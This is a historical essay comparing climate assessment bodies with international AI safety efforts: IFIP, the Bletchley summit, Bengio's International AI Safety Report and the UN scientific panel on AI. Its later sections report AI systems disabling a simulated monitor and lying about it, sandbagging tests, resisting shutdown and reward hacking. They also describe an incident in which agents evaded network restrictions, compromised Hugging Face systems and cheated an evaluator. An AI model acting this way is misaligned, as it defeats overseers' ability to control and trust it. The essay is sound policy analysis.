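Seventeen papers, more than a quarter of the total, came under pattern recognition and machine learning. Some were about reading printed characters or finding documents, but others were plainly early work on artificial intelligence. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon reported on a general problem-solving program, which compared the current state of a problem with the goal and looked for steps that would reduce the difference. Another speaker described a program that proved theorems in geometry. Tom Kilburn, who had helped to build the Manchester computer, and two other scientists from Britain called their paper *Experiments in machine learning and thinking*.

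None of the session headings, paper titles or subjects of the 12 afternoon symposia is about the effects of computers on society or human control over them. The symposia ranged from linear programming to machine translation, and the session on the future was about hardware, such as magnetic films and circuits that work at very low temperatures. Wiener gave his warning about learning machines to American scientists in Chicago six months later.

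Participants came to the conference to exchange results, and UNESCO had not designed it to advise governments. Scientists attended as individuals, as they later did at Villach, but the rules also barred any proposal that needed a vote. Nobody asked them for recommendations at the end of the week, unlike at Villach, where James Bruce did.

Titles don't fully show what people said. UNESCO also planned evening lectures and a round-table discussion for non-specialists, and left the details for its daily bulletin. Someone could easily have raised the social effects of computers at these events, but if so, it did not lead to a resolution or a committee on the subject.

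### IFIP

The conference led to the founding of IFIP in 1960, under UNESCO's auspices. Isaac Auerbach, an American engineer who had helped UNESCO plan the conference, became its first president. Passman recalls that UNESCO thought it essential to encourage a non-governmental community in computing, and that American professionals played a key role. IFIP's stated aims were to support information processing in its members' countries and to encourage technology transfer to developing nations. Its headquarters are now in Laxenburg, near Vienna.

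IFIP works through technical committees. Each covers one field and contains smaller working groups, whose members are volunteers with other jobs. There are now 14 committees and more than 100 groups. This structure brings specialists together efficiently, but a subject needs its own committee, or a persistent supporter on another, to get attention.

IFIP's early work dealt with computer users' practical needs. The 1959 conference had discussed ALGOL, a programming language meant to run on computers from different manufacturers, and an IFIP working group later took responsibility for it. IFIP and the International Computation Centre, which both wanted people in different countries to understand each other's computers, also produced a vocabulary of information processing in 1966.

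IFIP took up social questions in 1974, when it held a conference in Vienna called "Human Choice and Computers". Trade unionists took part, and the proceedings were co-edited by Enid Mumford, a British social scientist who studied how employees could help design the computer systems they would have to use. In 1976 IFIP set up a committee on computers and society, which continued the conference series, including meetings in Stockholm in 1985 on national computer policies and in Dublin in 1990 on assessing information technology.

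The 1974 title comes close to the machine-intelligence warnings, since a machine beyond human control would leave people with very little choice. But the early computer systems mostly affected employees, and their employers had made the decisions. Trade unions could negotiate about those decisions, but not yet about an ultraintelligent machine, because nobody had built one.

In the 1980s, IFIP added a twelfth technical committee, on artificial intelligence, separate from the ninth, on computers and society. Specialists in AI could therefore meet under one committee and specialists in social effects under the other. Some people must have known both, but the long-term risks of AI belonged to neither group in particular.

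IFIP was also an associate of ICSU, though without the standing of a full scientific union. ICSU had commissioned the assessments of carbon dioxide and nuclear winter through SCOPE, but there is no sign that IFIP asked for a similar assessment of machine intelligence.

### Machine risk in the records

The best overview of the intergovernmental work dates from the month before the Villach conference. In *Informatics and Development*, Valantin and Arkin (1985) described the programmes of 11 bodies, most of them intergovernmental, using published material and conversations with staff. They wrote it for a meeting on what its organisers called the informatics revolution. Maurice Strong, the Canadian who had organised the 1972 Stockholm conference on the environment and then become the first head of UNEP, also wrote a paper for the meeting, about what computers meant for poor countries. It is reproduced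 in North South Roundtable's *The Informatics Revolution and the Developing Countries*.

The table brings together the subjects on which these bodies and IFIP worked.

| Subject | Examples |
|---|---|
| Employment | The International Labour Organisation studied job losses from new technology, especially among women; IFIP discussed computers and work in Vienna |
| Privacy | The IBI held conferences on data crossing borders; a UN centre on multinational companies studied the flow of personal data |
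| Education | The IBI trained specialists; UNESCO tried out computer teaching in schools with partners in China and Algeria; IFIP had a committee on education |
| Development | The IBI and UNESCO helped governments plan; the UN's industrial organisation surveyed electronics industries in six countries |
| Standards | IFIP looked after ALGOL; the IBI worked on Arabic text |

Some of these programmes dealt with the harm new technologies might do. A Commonwealth working group on technological change argued that governments should forecast new technologies so that they could reduce the damage to jobs and society. The Advance Technology Alert System, run by a UN centre for science and technology, came closer still to an assessment body. It was meant to identify early any technology that "may adversely affect the development process", as well as technologies that might help. It published a bulletin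 for policymakers twice a year, with each issue covering one technology, and was also meant to connect forecasters in different countries.

The second issue of the bulletin was due to cover automation based on microelectronics, and the next was to cover information technology. A UN body thus had a duty to look for harmful technologies and an interest in computers. But because it judged technologies by their effect on developing countries, it would have had difficulty fitting a machine that might exceed human intelligence in fifty years into its work, though one that put Caribbean workers out of a job would have been relevant at once.

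UNESCO's informatics section was also preparing four case studies of the social and cultural effects of computers in 1984–85. One topic was the use of microcomputers. The section's partners included the IBI, IFIP and ICSU. This partnership of governments and scientists was computing's nearest equivalent to the one between WMO, UNEP and ICSU that sponsored Villach. In the same period the US National Research Council planned a symposium on how developing countries could use robotics and expert systems, which are programs that imitate the reasoning of a specialist.

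In their 11 descriptions, Valantin and Arkin mention no study of machines that exceed human intelligence or escape human control, with one possible exception at the IBI. In the early 1980s the IBI set up "reflection groups" to study and report on new developments. One was on "informatics and intelligence". Others dealt with social and cultural effects, future prospects, and sovereignty in Latin America. The Latin American group led to the founding of a club to promote regional cooperation in computing. Valantin and Arkin do not say what the group on intelligence concluded, or whether it discussed artificial intelligence, the effect of computers on human thinking, or both.

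The IBI did not make long-term effects a priority. In 1985 it said in a conference volume on water resources that tomorrow's problems were among its main concerns. But Valantin and Arkin reported the same year that the IBI thought computing was changing too quickly for it to concentrate on the longer-term effects. Their account is more believable, because it fits a programme full of training courses and national plans, and because an organisation advertising itself has good reason to mention the future. Wiener, by contrast, had seen the speed of machines as a reason to think ahead.

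The IBI's archives may contain a better answer, including any report the group on intelligence wrote. UNESCO received them after the IBI closed, but lacked the time and money to open more than a small part. Staff forgot about the other 90 per cent or so until 2010, when Pohle and UNESCO's chief archivist found them in a barred cellar room at the Paris headquarters.

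## The Bletchley summit and the International AI Safety Report

On 7 June 2018, thirty years after the IBI closed, Canada and France called for an international study group on artificial intelligence. In the Government of Canada's *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence* (2018), they hoped it would become "a global point of reference" for research results and good practice. They named it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which was close to the IPCC's name but without the word "intergovernmental".

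They announced the panel's mandate that December at a G7 conference, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The panel would write reports and assessments at its members' request, drawing on scientists, governments, companies and civil society. But the Prime Minister of Canada said its mission was to support and guide "the responsible adoption of AI". The eight suggested themes included privacy, trust and the future of work. None was about machines that might exceed human intelligence or escape human control, although the mandate was broad enough to allow a study of them.

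The plan became the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. FCC Singapore's *Launch of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence by 15 Founding Members* presents the launch as the result of the 2018 appeal. The founders were the European Union and 14 countries, including the United States but not China. Science|Business' *Global artificial intelligence research council launches* reports that the founders wanted to "bridge the gap between theory and practice on AI policy". Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, the method behind most current AI, co-chaired the working group on responsible AI. The partnership gave governments a place to discuss how to use AI well, but they still had no regular scientific assessment of how dangerous it might become.

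### An "IPCC for AI"

On 19 October 2023, two weeks before the British government was due to host a summit on AI safety, *We need an AI equivalent of the IPCC* (Suleyman, 2023) proposed an International Panel on AI Safety. Mustafa Suleyman, who had co-founded the AI companies DeepMind and Inflection, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, who had run Google. They thought politicians did not understand AI well enough to regulate it, and wanted an independent body to report regularly on what AI systems could do, what risks they posed and what was likely to come next.

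Eight days later the Carnegie Endowment, an American research institute, published a list of design principles for the panel. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, co-wrote *Proposal for an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Safety (IPAIS)* (Suleyman, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2023). Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also called for a body like the IPCC, according to International Business Times UK's *Google DeepMind Chief Believes AI Risk Is Similar To Climate Crisis*.

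Suleyman and Schmidt liked that the IPCC reviews existing research without doing its own. They also wanted to copy its broad international membership and its practice of informing policy without making it. But they wanted computer scientists and researchers to run their panel, "rather than political appointees or diplomats". The proposal therefore left out the government delegates, whose role had distinguished the IPCC from the AGGG.

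The Carnegie proposal also went beyond the IPCC's job by having the panel help produce measures of AI progress where researchers lacked agreed ones. Climate scientists had less need of such help, because WMO's members had spent decades agreeing on how to take measurements.

Companies do much of the most advanced AI research, so the panel would have needed their cooperation. Suleyman and his colleagues wanted the panel to protect commercial secrets and have no regulatory power. Several of them ran or had run AI companies. They knew what information a panel would need, but they also had an interest in keeping it from becoming a regulator.

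### Two days at Bletchley Park

The summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where Turing and Good had worked as codebreakers. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union signed a declaration, and the UK government (2023) highlighted the presence of both the United States and China. Company executives, academics and civil society groups joined officials in the first day's discussions.

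The second day included a smaller meeting on safety testing. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists leaders representing ten countries and the European Union, but not China. It also lists ten companies, including Inflection, Anthropic and OpenAI.

The declaration begins with the benefits of AI. In its best-known phrase, the signatories acknowledged the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from AI models (Chambers, Technology Record). They saw particular dangers at the "frontier", meaning from the most capable systems. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists misuse, problems of control and cybersecurity among the dangers the declaration covers, along with broader concerns about human rights, fairness and privacy. Governments had thus signed a version of the warning that Turing and Wiener gave in the 1950s, though they did not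 promise to limit what anyone could build.

The governments at the summit published their declaration on the first day, while talks were continuing, so officials must have settled most of the wording beforehand. The scientific preparation was modest. The British government had written a discussion paper for the summit, *Frontier AI*, and eight experts commented on it. The government warned readers that the paper did not represent the experts' views or government policy.

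The British government commissioned Bengio to chair a fuller review, the "State of the Science" report, and announced in *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) that the other countries at Bletchley had agreed to support it. The report later became the International AI Safety Report.

### How the experts write the report

Bengio has final responsibility for the report, and he and the other writers have full discretion over its content. The 2026 edition had more than 30 writers. Specialists reviewed early drafts of its chapters, and a combined draft then went to senior researchers, companies, civil society organisations and an Expert Advisory Panel. The writers decided which comments to accept.

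Governments nominate the advisory panel's members. For the January 2025 edition, the United States chose a Commerce Department official, Canada its chief science adviser and Japan a researcher at Sony. These members had closer ties to governments than the scientists at Villach, who attended in a personal capacity, but they advise Bengio and cannot veto his text.

In early 2024 the UK government said the IPCC had helped inspire the report's guiding principles, but Bengio's team did not adopt the IPCC's line-by-line approval. Members of the advisory panel who still disagreed with a nearly final draft of the first report could ask Bengio to print their objections at the back.

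Only Ciarán Seoighe, Ireland's nominee, had his objections printed. He found the tone "excessively negative" and feared that policymakers might think the outlook was bleak whatever they did. He also wanted later editions to cover AI's effects on education and democracy, and the use of human rights assessments. Bengio could publish on time with these objections included, whereas at the IPCC a delegate with the same complaint could have held up the summary until the others agreed to change it.

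Companies had no part in the first report because Bengio wanted to avoid conflicts of interest. He later invited their comments because they had produced most recent advances and a good deal of safety research. Fourteen companies reviewed the January 2025 edition, and eighteen reviewed the 2026 edition, including OpenAI for the first time.

The report's secretariat is at the UK AI Security Institute (called the AI Safety Institute until 2025) and at Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. The British institute gives the report the staff and money that the AGGG lacked, but it belongs to one government.

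The writers also have to keep up with a fast-moving subject. They finished the January 2025 edition on 5 December 2024. Before it appeared, OpenAI announced that a new model, o3, had beaten every earlier model on several difficult tests of programming and reasoning. On one of these tests, o3 performed at a level that Bengio and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach. He added a note warning that AI had gained new abilities since the writers finished.

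An IPCC assessment takes six or seven years, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Much of a report on AI that took that long would be out of date by the time it was published. Even a yearly report can leave long gaps. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), on the website Dear Hueman, mentions two interim updates in late 2025.

### Three editions

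| Edition | Contributors | Who nominated the advisory panel |
|---|---|---|
| Interim, May 2024 | 75 experts | 30 countries, the EU and the UN |
| First full report, January 2025 | 96 experts | The same 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) |
| Second report, 3 February 2026 | More than 100 experts | 29 of those countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD |

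The United States is the missing country in 2026, and it had left the IPCC the month before. China has nominated a member for all three editions. PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) mentions nominees from "more than 30 countries and international organisations", which includes the three organisations. Nominating an adviser does not commit a government to the findings, and each edition carries a disclaimer saying so.

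All three editions cover general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many different tasks. The interim report, *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024), was published for a summit in Seoul. It said that AI was already causing harm through scams, faked images and biased decisions, and that the worst later outcomes might include mass unemployment, terrorism that used AI, or humanity losing control of the technology. It found no consensus on how likely these outcomes were or when they might happen. Researchers could not explain how the systems arrived at their answers, and no existing method gave a numerical guarantee of safety.

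The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) divided the risks into malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. It also reported that many companies were investing in AI agents, which can plan and act with little human supervision. Its contributors still disagreed on questions "minor and major". This edition had long sections on bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. The 2026 edition left out most of these to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems.

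The 2026 edition, based on research published before December 2025, contained more evidence of danger. In one competition, an AI agent found 77 per cent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Criminals and groups associated with governments were using AI in cyberattacks. Several companies had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. Testing had become less reliable because models more often showed signs of distinguishing tests from ordinary use. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated plans for managing such risks, but most of these measures were voluntary.

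### What the experts disagree about

Bengio and colleagues cite warnings by Turing, Good and Wiener in their chapter on loss of control. Scientists nominated by governments were now advising on an assessment of these warnings, 75 years after Turing's first radio talk.

The International AI Safety Report defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people either cannot regain it or can do so only at extreme cost. For this to happen, the systems would need both the necessary abilities, such as evading supervision and carrying out long plans, and a tendency to use them against people's wishes. People would also have to deploy the systems where they could do serious damage, perhaps with access to power grids or large computing centres.

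There is some laboratory evidence for the first two. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated monitoring system and then gave false accounts of what they had done. In another experiment, researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent still went to the old location. The coin experiment is a small, harmless example of Wiener's worry about giving a machine the wrong purpose.

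Bengio and colleagues judged that the AI systems of late 2025 could not cause a loss of control. The systems failed at long tasks and could not reliably complete important steps in copying themselves to other computers. But the length of the tasks that agents could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The experts are deeply divided about the future. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities, or that people monitoring them will notice dangerous behaviour in time. The two groups disagree about how the technology will develop, how systems will behave and how people will use them. They also disagree about which abilities a system would need, and at what level.

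### Bletchley and Villach

| | Villach, 1985 | Bletchley, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Called by | WMO, UNEP and ICSU | The British government |
| Participants | Experts in a personal capacity | Governments, companies, academics and civil society |
| Earlier work | Two conferences and three years of commissioned research | A government discussion paper |
| Agreed result | A range for future warming, and advice to governments | A declaration, and support for a scientific report |
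| Follow-up | The AGGG, within nine months | Bengio's interim report, after six months |

People used both the Villach and Bletchley meetings to warn governments about harm that lay mostly in the future and to argue that waiting for proof would be risky. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes an "evidence dilemma": governments that act early may choose bad policies, but those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Both meetings also led to expert reviews whose wording governments did not have to approve. Bengio's team resembles the AGGG in this respect, though governments have less reason to distrust it because their own nominees see the drafts.

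But at Villach the scientific assessment came before the advice to governments, whereas at Bletchley governments first declared that the harm could be catastrophic and then asked scientists to find out what was known. In form, the summit more closely resembled the 1988 Toronto conference, since a single government hosted each, but the Toronto delegates had earlier scientific work to draw on.

Who called the meetings also matters. Villach's sponsors were standing organisations that could act on its report. The AI summits moved from Britain to South Korea, France and India, and each host could choose a different emphasis; India, for example, called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. The International AI Safety Report has still lasted better than this might suggest, because Britain kept funding the secretariat after a change of government in 2024.

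The difference in findings is the hardest to explain away. The scientists at Villach agreed on the cause of warming and on a range for how much to expect, though the range was wide. AI experts disagree about whether the gravest outcome is possible at all. The International AI Safety Report 2026 used four OECD scenarios for progress up to 2030, from stagnation to rapid acceleration, much as SCOPE had used different scenarios for emissions. Climate modellers could then calculate a temperature from the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Nobody has a comparable way to calculate, from an AI system's abilities, the probability that people will lose control of it.

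The contrast comes partly from method, since the participants at Villach were trying to agree on a statement, while Bengio set out to record differences of opinion. But no method would have produced an agreed range for loss of control like the one climate assessments had been giving since 1979.

Bengio's report also still has no permanent host. In January 2025 the UK government agreed with the participating countries to provide the secretariat until they settled on "a suitable long-term international home" (UK government, 2025). The UK was still providing the secretariat for the 2026 edition, by which time the UN had created its own scientific panel.

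## The United Nations scientific panel on AI

Yoshua Bengio now leads two international assessments of AI. The British government commissioned the first, and the UN General Assembly created the second, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel's members elected him as one of their two chairs in March 2026. Its reports go to all 193 member states, so experts on machine intelligence now have a regular way to put evidence before the world's governments, which Turing, Wiener and Good lacked.

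### From an advisory body to a resolution

In 2023 Secretary-General António Guterres convened a temporary High-Level Advisory Body on AI. According to Minkara (2026), who works at the UN's information centre in Washington, its members spent nearly a year identifying gaps in international discussion of AI. They concluded that governments needed a scientifically grounded account of the facts, and in their final report in 2024 they proposed a scientific panel and a global dialogue. The General Assembly decided to create both in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation that it adopted on 22 September that year.

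The Compact left the details open. The first draft of the panel's terms appeared on 19 March 2025, and researchers at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) revised their proposals to account for it. Governments then negotiated until August.

Countries disagreed most about how far governments should guide the panel. Tony Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, describes the dispute in his article for the Council on Foreign Relations. The bloc wanted a limited channel for governments to give the panel administrative guidance, and a larger role in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.

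In 1987 the United States asked for a climate assessment with governments as members. Bolin supported that approach because developing countries did not trust reports they had no part in. In 2025 the richer countries accepted half of his argument, and experts from developing countries got seats on the AI panel without their governments becoming members.

Negotiators agreed more easily that technology companies should have no influence. Governments also wanted to limit the involvement of UN agencies, because these agencies compete for shrinking donations and lobby governments to enlarge their mandates. The negotiators were unwilling to give the secretariat to the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, and asked Guterres to draw on the whole UN system. That office now coordinates the secretariat anyway, with staff from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) and UNESCO, which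 once quarrelled with the IBI over who was competent in informatics.

Governments also narrowed the panel's subject as they revised the text. The second revision (UN, 2025) mentioned the "non-military domain" only to describe the Global Digital Compact. The fourth, dated 17 July (UN, 2025), limited the panel's own activities to that domain, and the final text kept this wording. The panel therefore may not study Wiener's worst case, a learning machine for nuclear war.

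The General Assembly adopted resolution 79/325, on the AI panel, without a vote on 26 August 2025. The United States let it pass, though it was evidently willing to oppose a text alone. At the same meeting, according to the UN's account of the session, it cast the only vote against a text on cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States.

### Choosing the members

In February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the panel's 40 members by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and the other 74 member states abstained or did not vote.

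Guterres had proposed the 40 names after an open call that drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. He said in the UN's *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN's digital office had reviewed the candidates. No country or employer could have more than two members, and UN employees could not serve. The United States, China and Germany have two members each, and the remaining 34 come from 34 other countries. Nineteen members are women. The UN's *Open Call for Candidates* stated that the position was unpaid.

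One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. Bengio, a Canadian, co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2021.

### Mandate and money

Members serve for three years, until 11 February 2029, and in a personal capacity, like the scientists at Villach. Governments set out their tasks in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). Each year the members review existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and write one summary report, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". They can therefore report that a safeguard fails, for example, but cannot recommend that governments ban the product. They may also write thematic briefs, form working groups and consult outside experts.

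The two chairs can discuss the panel's work with the General Assembly up to twice a year. Governments can give their views then, but they cannot change the text. According to the UN's *FAQ*, no one at the UN, including the secretariat, directs the scientific work or approves the findings.

The Assembly gave the panel no budget of its own. It asked Guterres to provide a secretariat "within existing resources" and encouraged governments, companies and foundations to make donations, which must be public. When Guterres presented his list of members in February, a journalist reminded him that the UN expected to run out of money in July, the month of the panel's first report. According to the UN's transcript, he replied that he had no doubt about finding funds for a purpose of such global interest.

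Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* reports that the panel received some money from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic organisation, but had not published the amounts.

### The preliminary report

The panel's members first met on 3 March 2026 and released the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) on 1 July. They plan to publish their first comprehensive report in 2027. The preliminary report covers seven broad fields, including economics and child safety, and the possible loss of control over machines is one of its many subjects.

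Its central idea is that by the time policymakers have clear evidence, it may be too late to act. Bengio's other report, which the panel cites, had described this "evidence dilemma" in February. The two assessments agree on much, but they share a chair and some evidence, so neither independently confirms the other.

The panel gives several reasons why the evidence comes late. The companies that build the most advanced systems also design most of the safety tests, and government experts mainly see the results that companies choose to share. A system may have memorised the answers to a public test during training. Other tests have become too easy. On one set of difficult science questions, the best score rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent, which leaves little room to distinguish between the best systems.

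Some systems also show signs of recognising when they are being tested, and could deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities so that people underestimate the danger. Climate scientists had many problems with their instruments, but measuring carbon dioxide does not change how it behaves.

The panel found that researchers lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems and have no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. In laboratory experiments, some systems have violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. One study found that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete was doubling every four to seven months. When several agents interact, they may also fail in new ways, for instance by colluding.

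Ressa told reporters that "control is not guaranteed" and that the panel had included findings only where there was broad scientific consensus, according to The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026). That requirement probably affected which findings the panel could include, because forty people can agree that control is not guaranteed much more easily than they can agree on how likely people are to lose it. The lack of a guarantee is a good reason for caution, but it does not show that a disaster is likely.

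The panel listed questions it could not yet answer. It found little evidence on whether existing rules and company policies work. It lacked standard measurements of the energy, water and minerals that AI uses, and knew little about the long-term effects of using AI every day. Most studies came from rich, English-speaking countries, and results from one country may not hold in another. For example, young Americans in the occupations most exposed to AI had seen a relative fall in employment of about 15 per cent, while Danish researchers found almost no effect.

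The panel also interpreted its limit to non-military subjects as excluding the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies, to the extent that this concerns the military domain. It may therefore have to leave to others part of the subject of AI help with biological weapons, which many governments and companies regard as one of the most serious dangers of AI.

### The Geneva dialogue

Governments received the report a few days before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia chaired the meeting, and the panel expected more than 30 of its members to attend. The Dialogue is open to companies, academics and campaigners as well as governments.

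The dialogue has much less power than the World Meteorological Congress, which could start a programme and instruct WMO's officials to run it. Participants in the dialogue exchange views and its chairs write a summary, but they cannot regulate anything.

The second meeting, planned for New York in May 2027, should get closer to a decision. Its chairs will consult governments to seek "common understandings" on which areas of AI governance should have priority. The results will contribute to a review of the Global Digital Compact at the Assembly session that opens in 2027. The UN calls the panel a standing body, but at that session, long before its members finish their first term, governments may also decide whether it continues.

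### The brief on AI agents

In July 2026 the AI company OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The panel chose this incident for its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, which it released on 21 September in an unedited version.

OpenAI had been training and testing the agents on cybersecurity tasks. Between May and July, the agents got around network restrictions, exchanged messages between runs that should have been separate, and compromised parts of both companies' systems. They also cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. No human directed the individual steps. The panel drew on both companies' disclosures and on an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

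The panel distinguished this from an ordinary mistake. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge, and a more capable system will make fewer such mistakes. But if a system pursues a goal that conflicts with what its user wants, better planning can make the problem worse by helping the system reach that goal. Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes the passage at length.

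The brief explains how training can produce such goals. When developers reward an agent for a high score, it may learn to exploit a flaw in the scoring (reward hacking) or to interfere with the scoring itself (reward tampering). This is much the same problem that Wiener described, of a machine given the wrong purpose.

Loss of control requires a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it and an environment that allows it. In the press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. In February, his other report had concluded that the systems of late 2025 could not cause a loss of control.

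However, the two assessments define loss of control differently. In the International AI Safety Report, it means that people cannot regain control, or can do so only at extreme cost. The panel's definition requires only that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system, so an incident could meet it even if engineers regained control after a few days.

The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control was or when it might happen. It argued that stopping these agents did not prove that people could stop more capable ones. The incident also had more ordinary causes: OpenAI's network isolation, handling of passwords and other credentials, monitoring and response had all failed. Better security would have helped, but security designed for today's systems may not be enough if agents learn to understand safeguards and plan around them.

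The panel also noted that no company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern. This is the closest its members have come to the meteorologists' old argument for sharing weather readings. They described accident reporting and safety checks in aviation, nuclear power and other fields, but presented these methods as options. Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* therefore overstated the panel's position when it reported that the UN had called for a comprehensive review of the technology.

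Two days after the brief appeared, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei briefed the UN Security Council, according to the Associated Press's *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council that it could be a risk to all...* (2026). The panel had just suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security, which is the Council's responsibility. But the panel cannot study military AI, so the Council will need other advisers on it.

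### The critics

Oweke counts four members whose main jobs are at large American technology companies. He doubts that the panel can stay free of the industry's influence, since companies fund much AI research and some have been accused of suppressing their employees' unfavourable findings. But the companies know things about their systems that nobody else does, so a panel without anyone from industry would lack some of that knowledge. The four could not approve a report alone, and they did not prevent the panel from writing that assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill".

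On 25 September, four days after the brief on OpenAI's agents, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported close ties between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. A tie to a donor does not prove that anyone changed a finding, and the brief was critical of OpenAI. But readers need details of the ties to judge whether they influenced the panel's findings.

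The Assembly required candidates to disclose financial, professional and personal interests when they applied, and members to keep disclosing them, but it did not require the UN to publish the declarations. Tech Policy Press complained in July that they were not public. A simple remedy would be to publish the declarations and the size of each donation.

The rules for writing reports are also vague. Governments could not agree on detailed principles, so their resolution does not explain how the panel should settle its procedures. At the IPCC, a plenary of member governments decides such matters. Guterres instead told the panel's experts to establish their own working methods within a few months, according to the UN's *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. The panel could hardly have published a report in July if governments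 had spent the spring negotiating its rules. Still, Oweke notes that thematic briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports, and the first brief dealt with the most contentious subject on the panel's list.

Tech Policy Press also objects to how the panel presents agreement. The members declared a "broad consensus" but added that nobody had to endorse every point, so readers cannot tell who disagreed about what. Bengio's first report for the British government handled this better by printing Seoighe's objections under his name.

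McNeil (2026) criticises the panel on political grounds in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN's Vision Entrenches It*. The panel warns that a few companies and countries control AI, but it also wants poorer countries to adopt the technology quickly, which may make them more dependent on those companies. The panel partly answers this in its report, which discusses local computing centres and models that countries can download and run themselves. McNeil is right, though, that no panel can decide by science alone what counts as an opportunity or a risk. The experts at Bellagio faced the same difficulty when they proposed a limit on warming.

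Some members have warned against apocalyptic language, but the co-chairs have not always avoided it. In the press release that the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) issued with its first report, Ressa said that the risks to "our species" were too high. The report is calmer and begins with a promise to avoid undue optimism or pessimism.

American opposition may harm the panel more than any of these criticisms. By the panel's figures, the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. American companies hold much of the information that the panel needs. Two American scientists serve on the panel despite their government's vote, but they cannot make those companies share that information.

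### Which climate body it resembles

| | AGGG | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | WMO, UNEP and ICSU chose the experts | Governments nominate authors; working group leaders choose them | Britain chose the chair; governments nominate advisers | The Secretary-General proposes members; the General Assembly appoints them |
| Funding | No budget; help from private foundations | Contributions, mainly from governments | Britain pays for the secretariat | Existing UN resources and donations |
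| Government approval | None | Line by line for summaries | None | None |
| Cycle | Reviews every two years | Six to seven years | About a year | One year, with briefs in between |
| Receiving body | None | Member governments and the UN climate negotiations | The governments taking part; no permanent body | The Global Dialogue and the General Assembly |

In its daily work, the panel is closer to the AGGG than to the IPCC, although people often call it an IPCC for AI. Like the AGGG, it consists of a few experts who serve in a personal capacity and write without government approval, and it depends partly on private donations. It is about six times as large, which answers some of the complaints about the AGGG's seven members speaking for every discipline.

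The panel differs from the AGGG mainly in its connection to governments. The AGGG had no formal way to put its findings before WMO's Congress, whereas the panel must report every year to a meeting that governments attend, and the General Assembly appointed all its members. The UN's 1988 study of nuclear winter is another precedent, since the Secretary-General appointed its 11 experts and governments did not edit their text, but that group's work ended with its report.

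The panel therefore comes close to what nobody tried in the 1980s, an AGGG with official standing and a duty to report. Funding is still the weak point. The United States does not support the panel despite its official standing, and it probably would not have supported an official AGGG either. The reasons may be different this time, since richer countries had argued for keeping governments out.

IPCC delegates argue over a summary sentence by sentence, so they find it difficult to reject it afterwards. The UN panel cannot easily copy this advantage. A government that dislikes the panel's findings can say that it never agreed to them, and the disclaimer at the front of the preliminary report confirms this. But because the panel's members did not need governments to agree, they were able to publish a brief on the Hugging Face incident about two months after OpenAI disclosed it, while governments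 at the IPCC have failed six times in a row to agree on a timetable.

In an October 2026 letter, scientists called for an international body to oversee AI. The panel could not do this under its present mandate, which does not allow it to set rules, enforce standards or recommend policies. The Global Dialogue cannot regulate either, so governments would have to give one of them new powers or create another body.

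## Why machine-intelligence warnings had no intergovernmental scientific host

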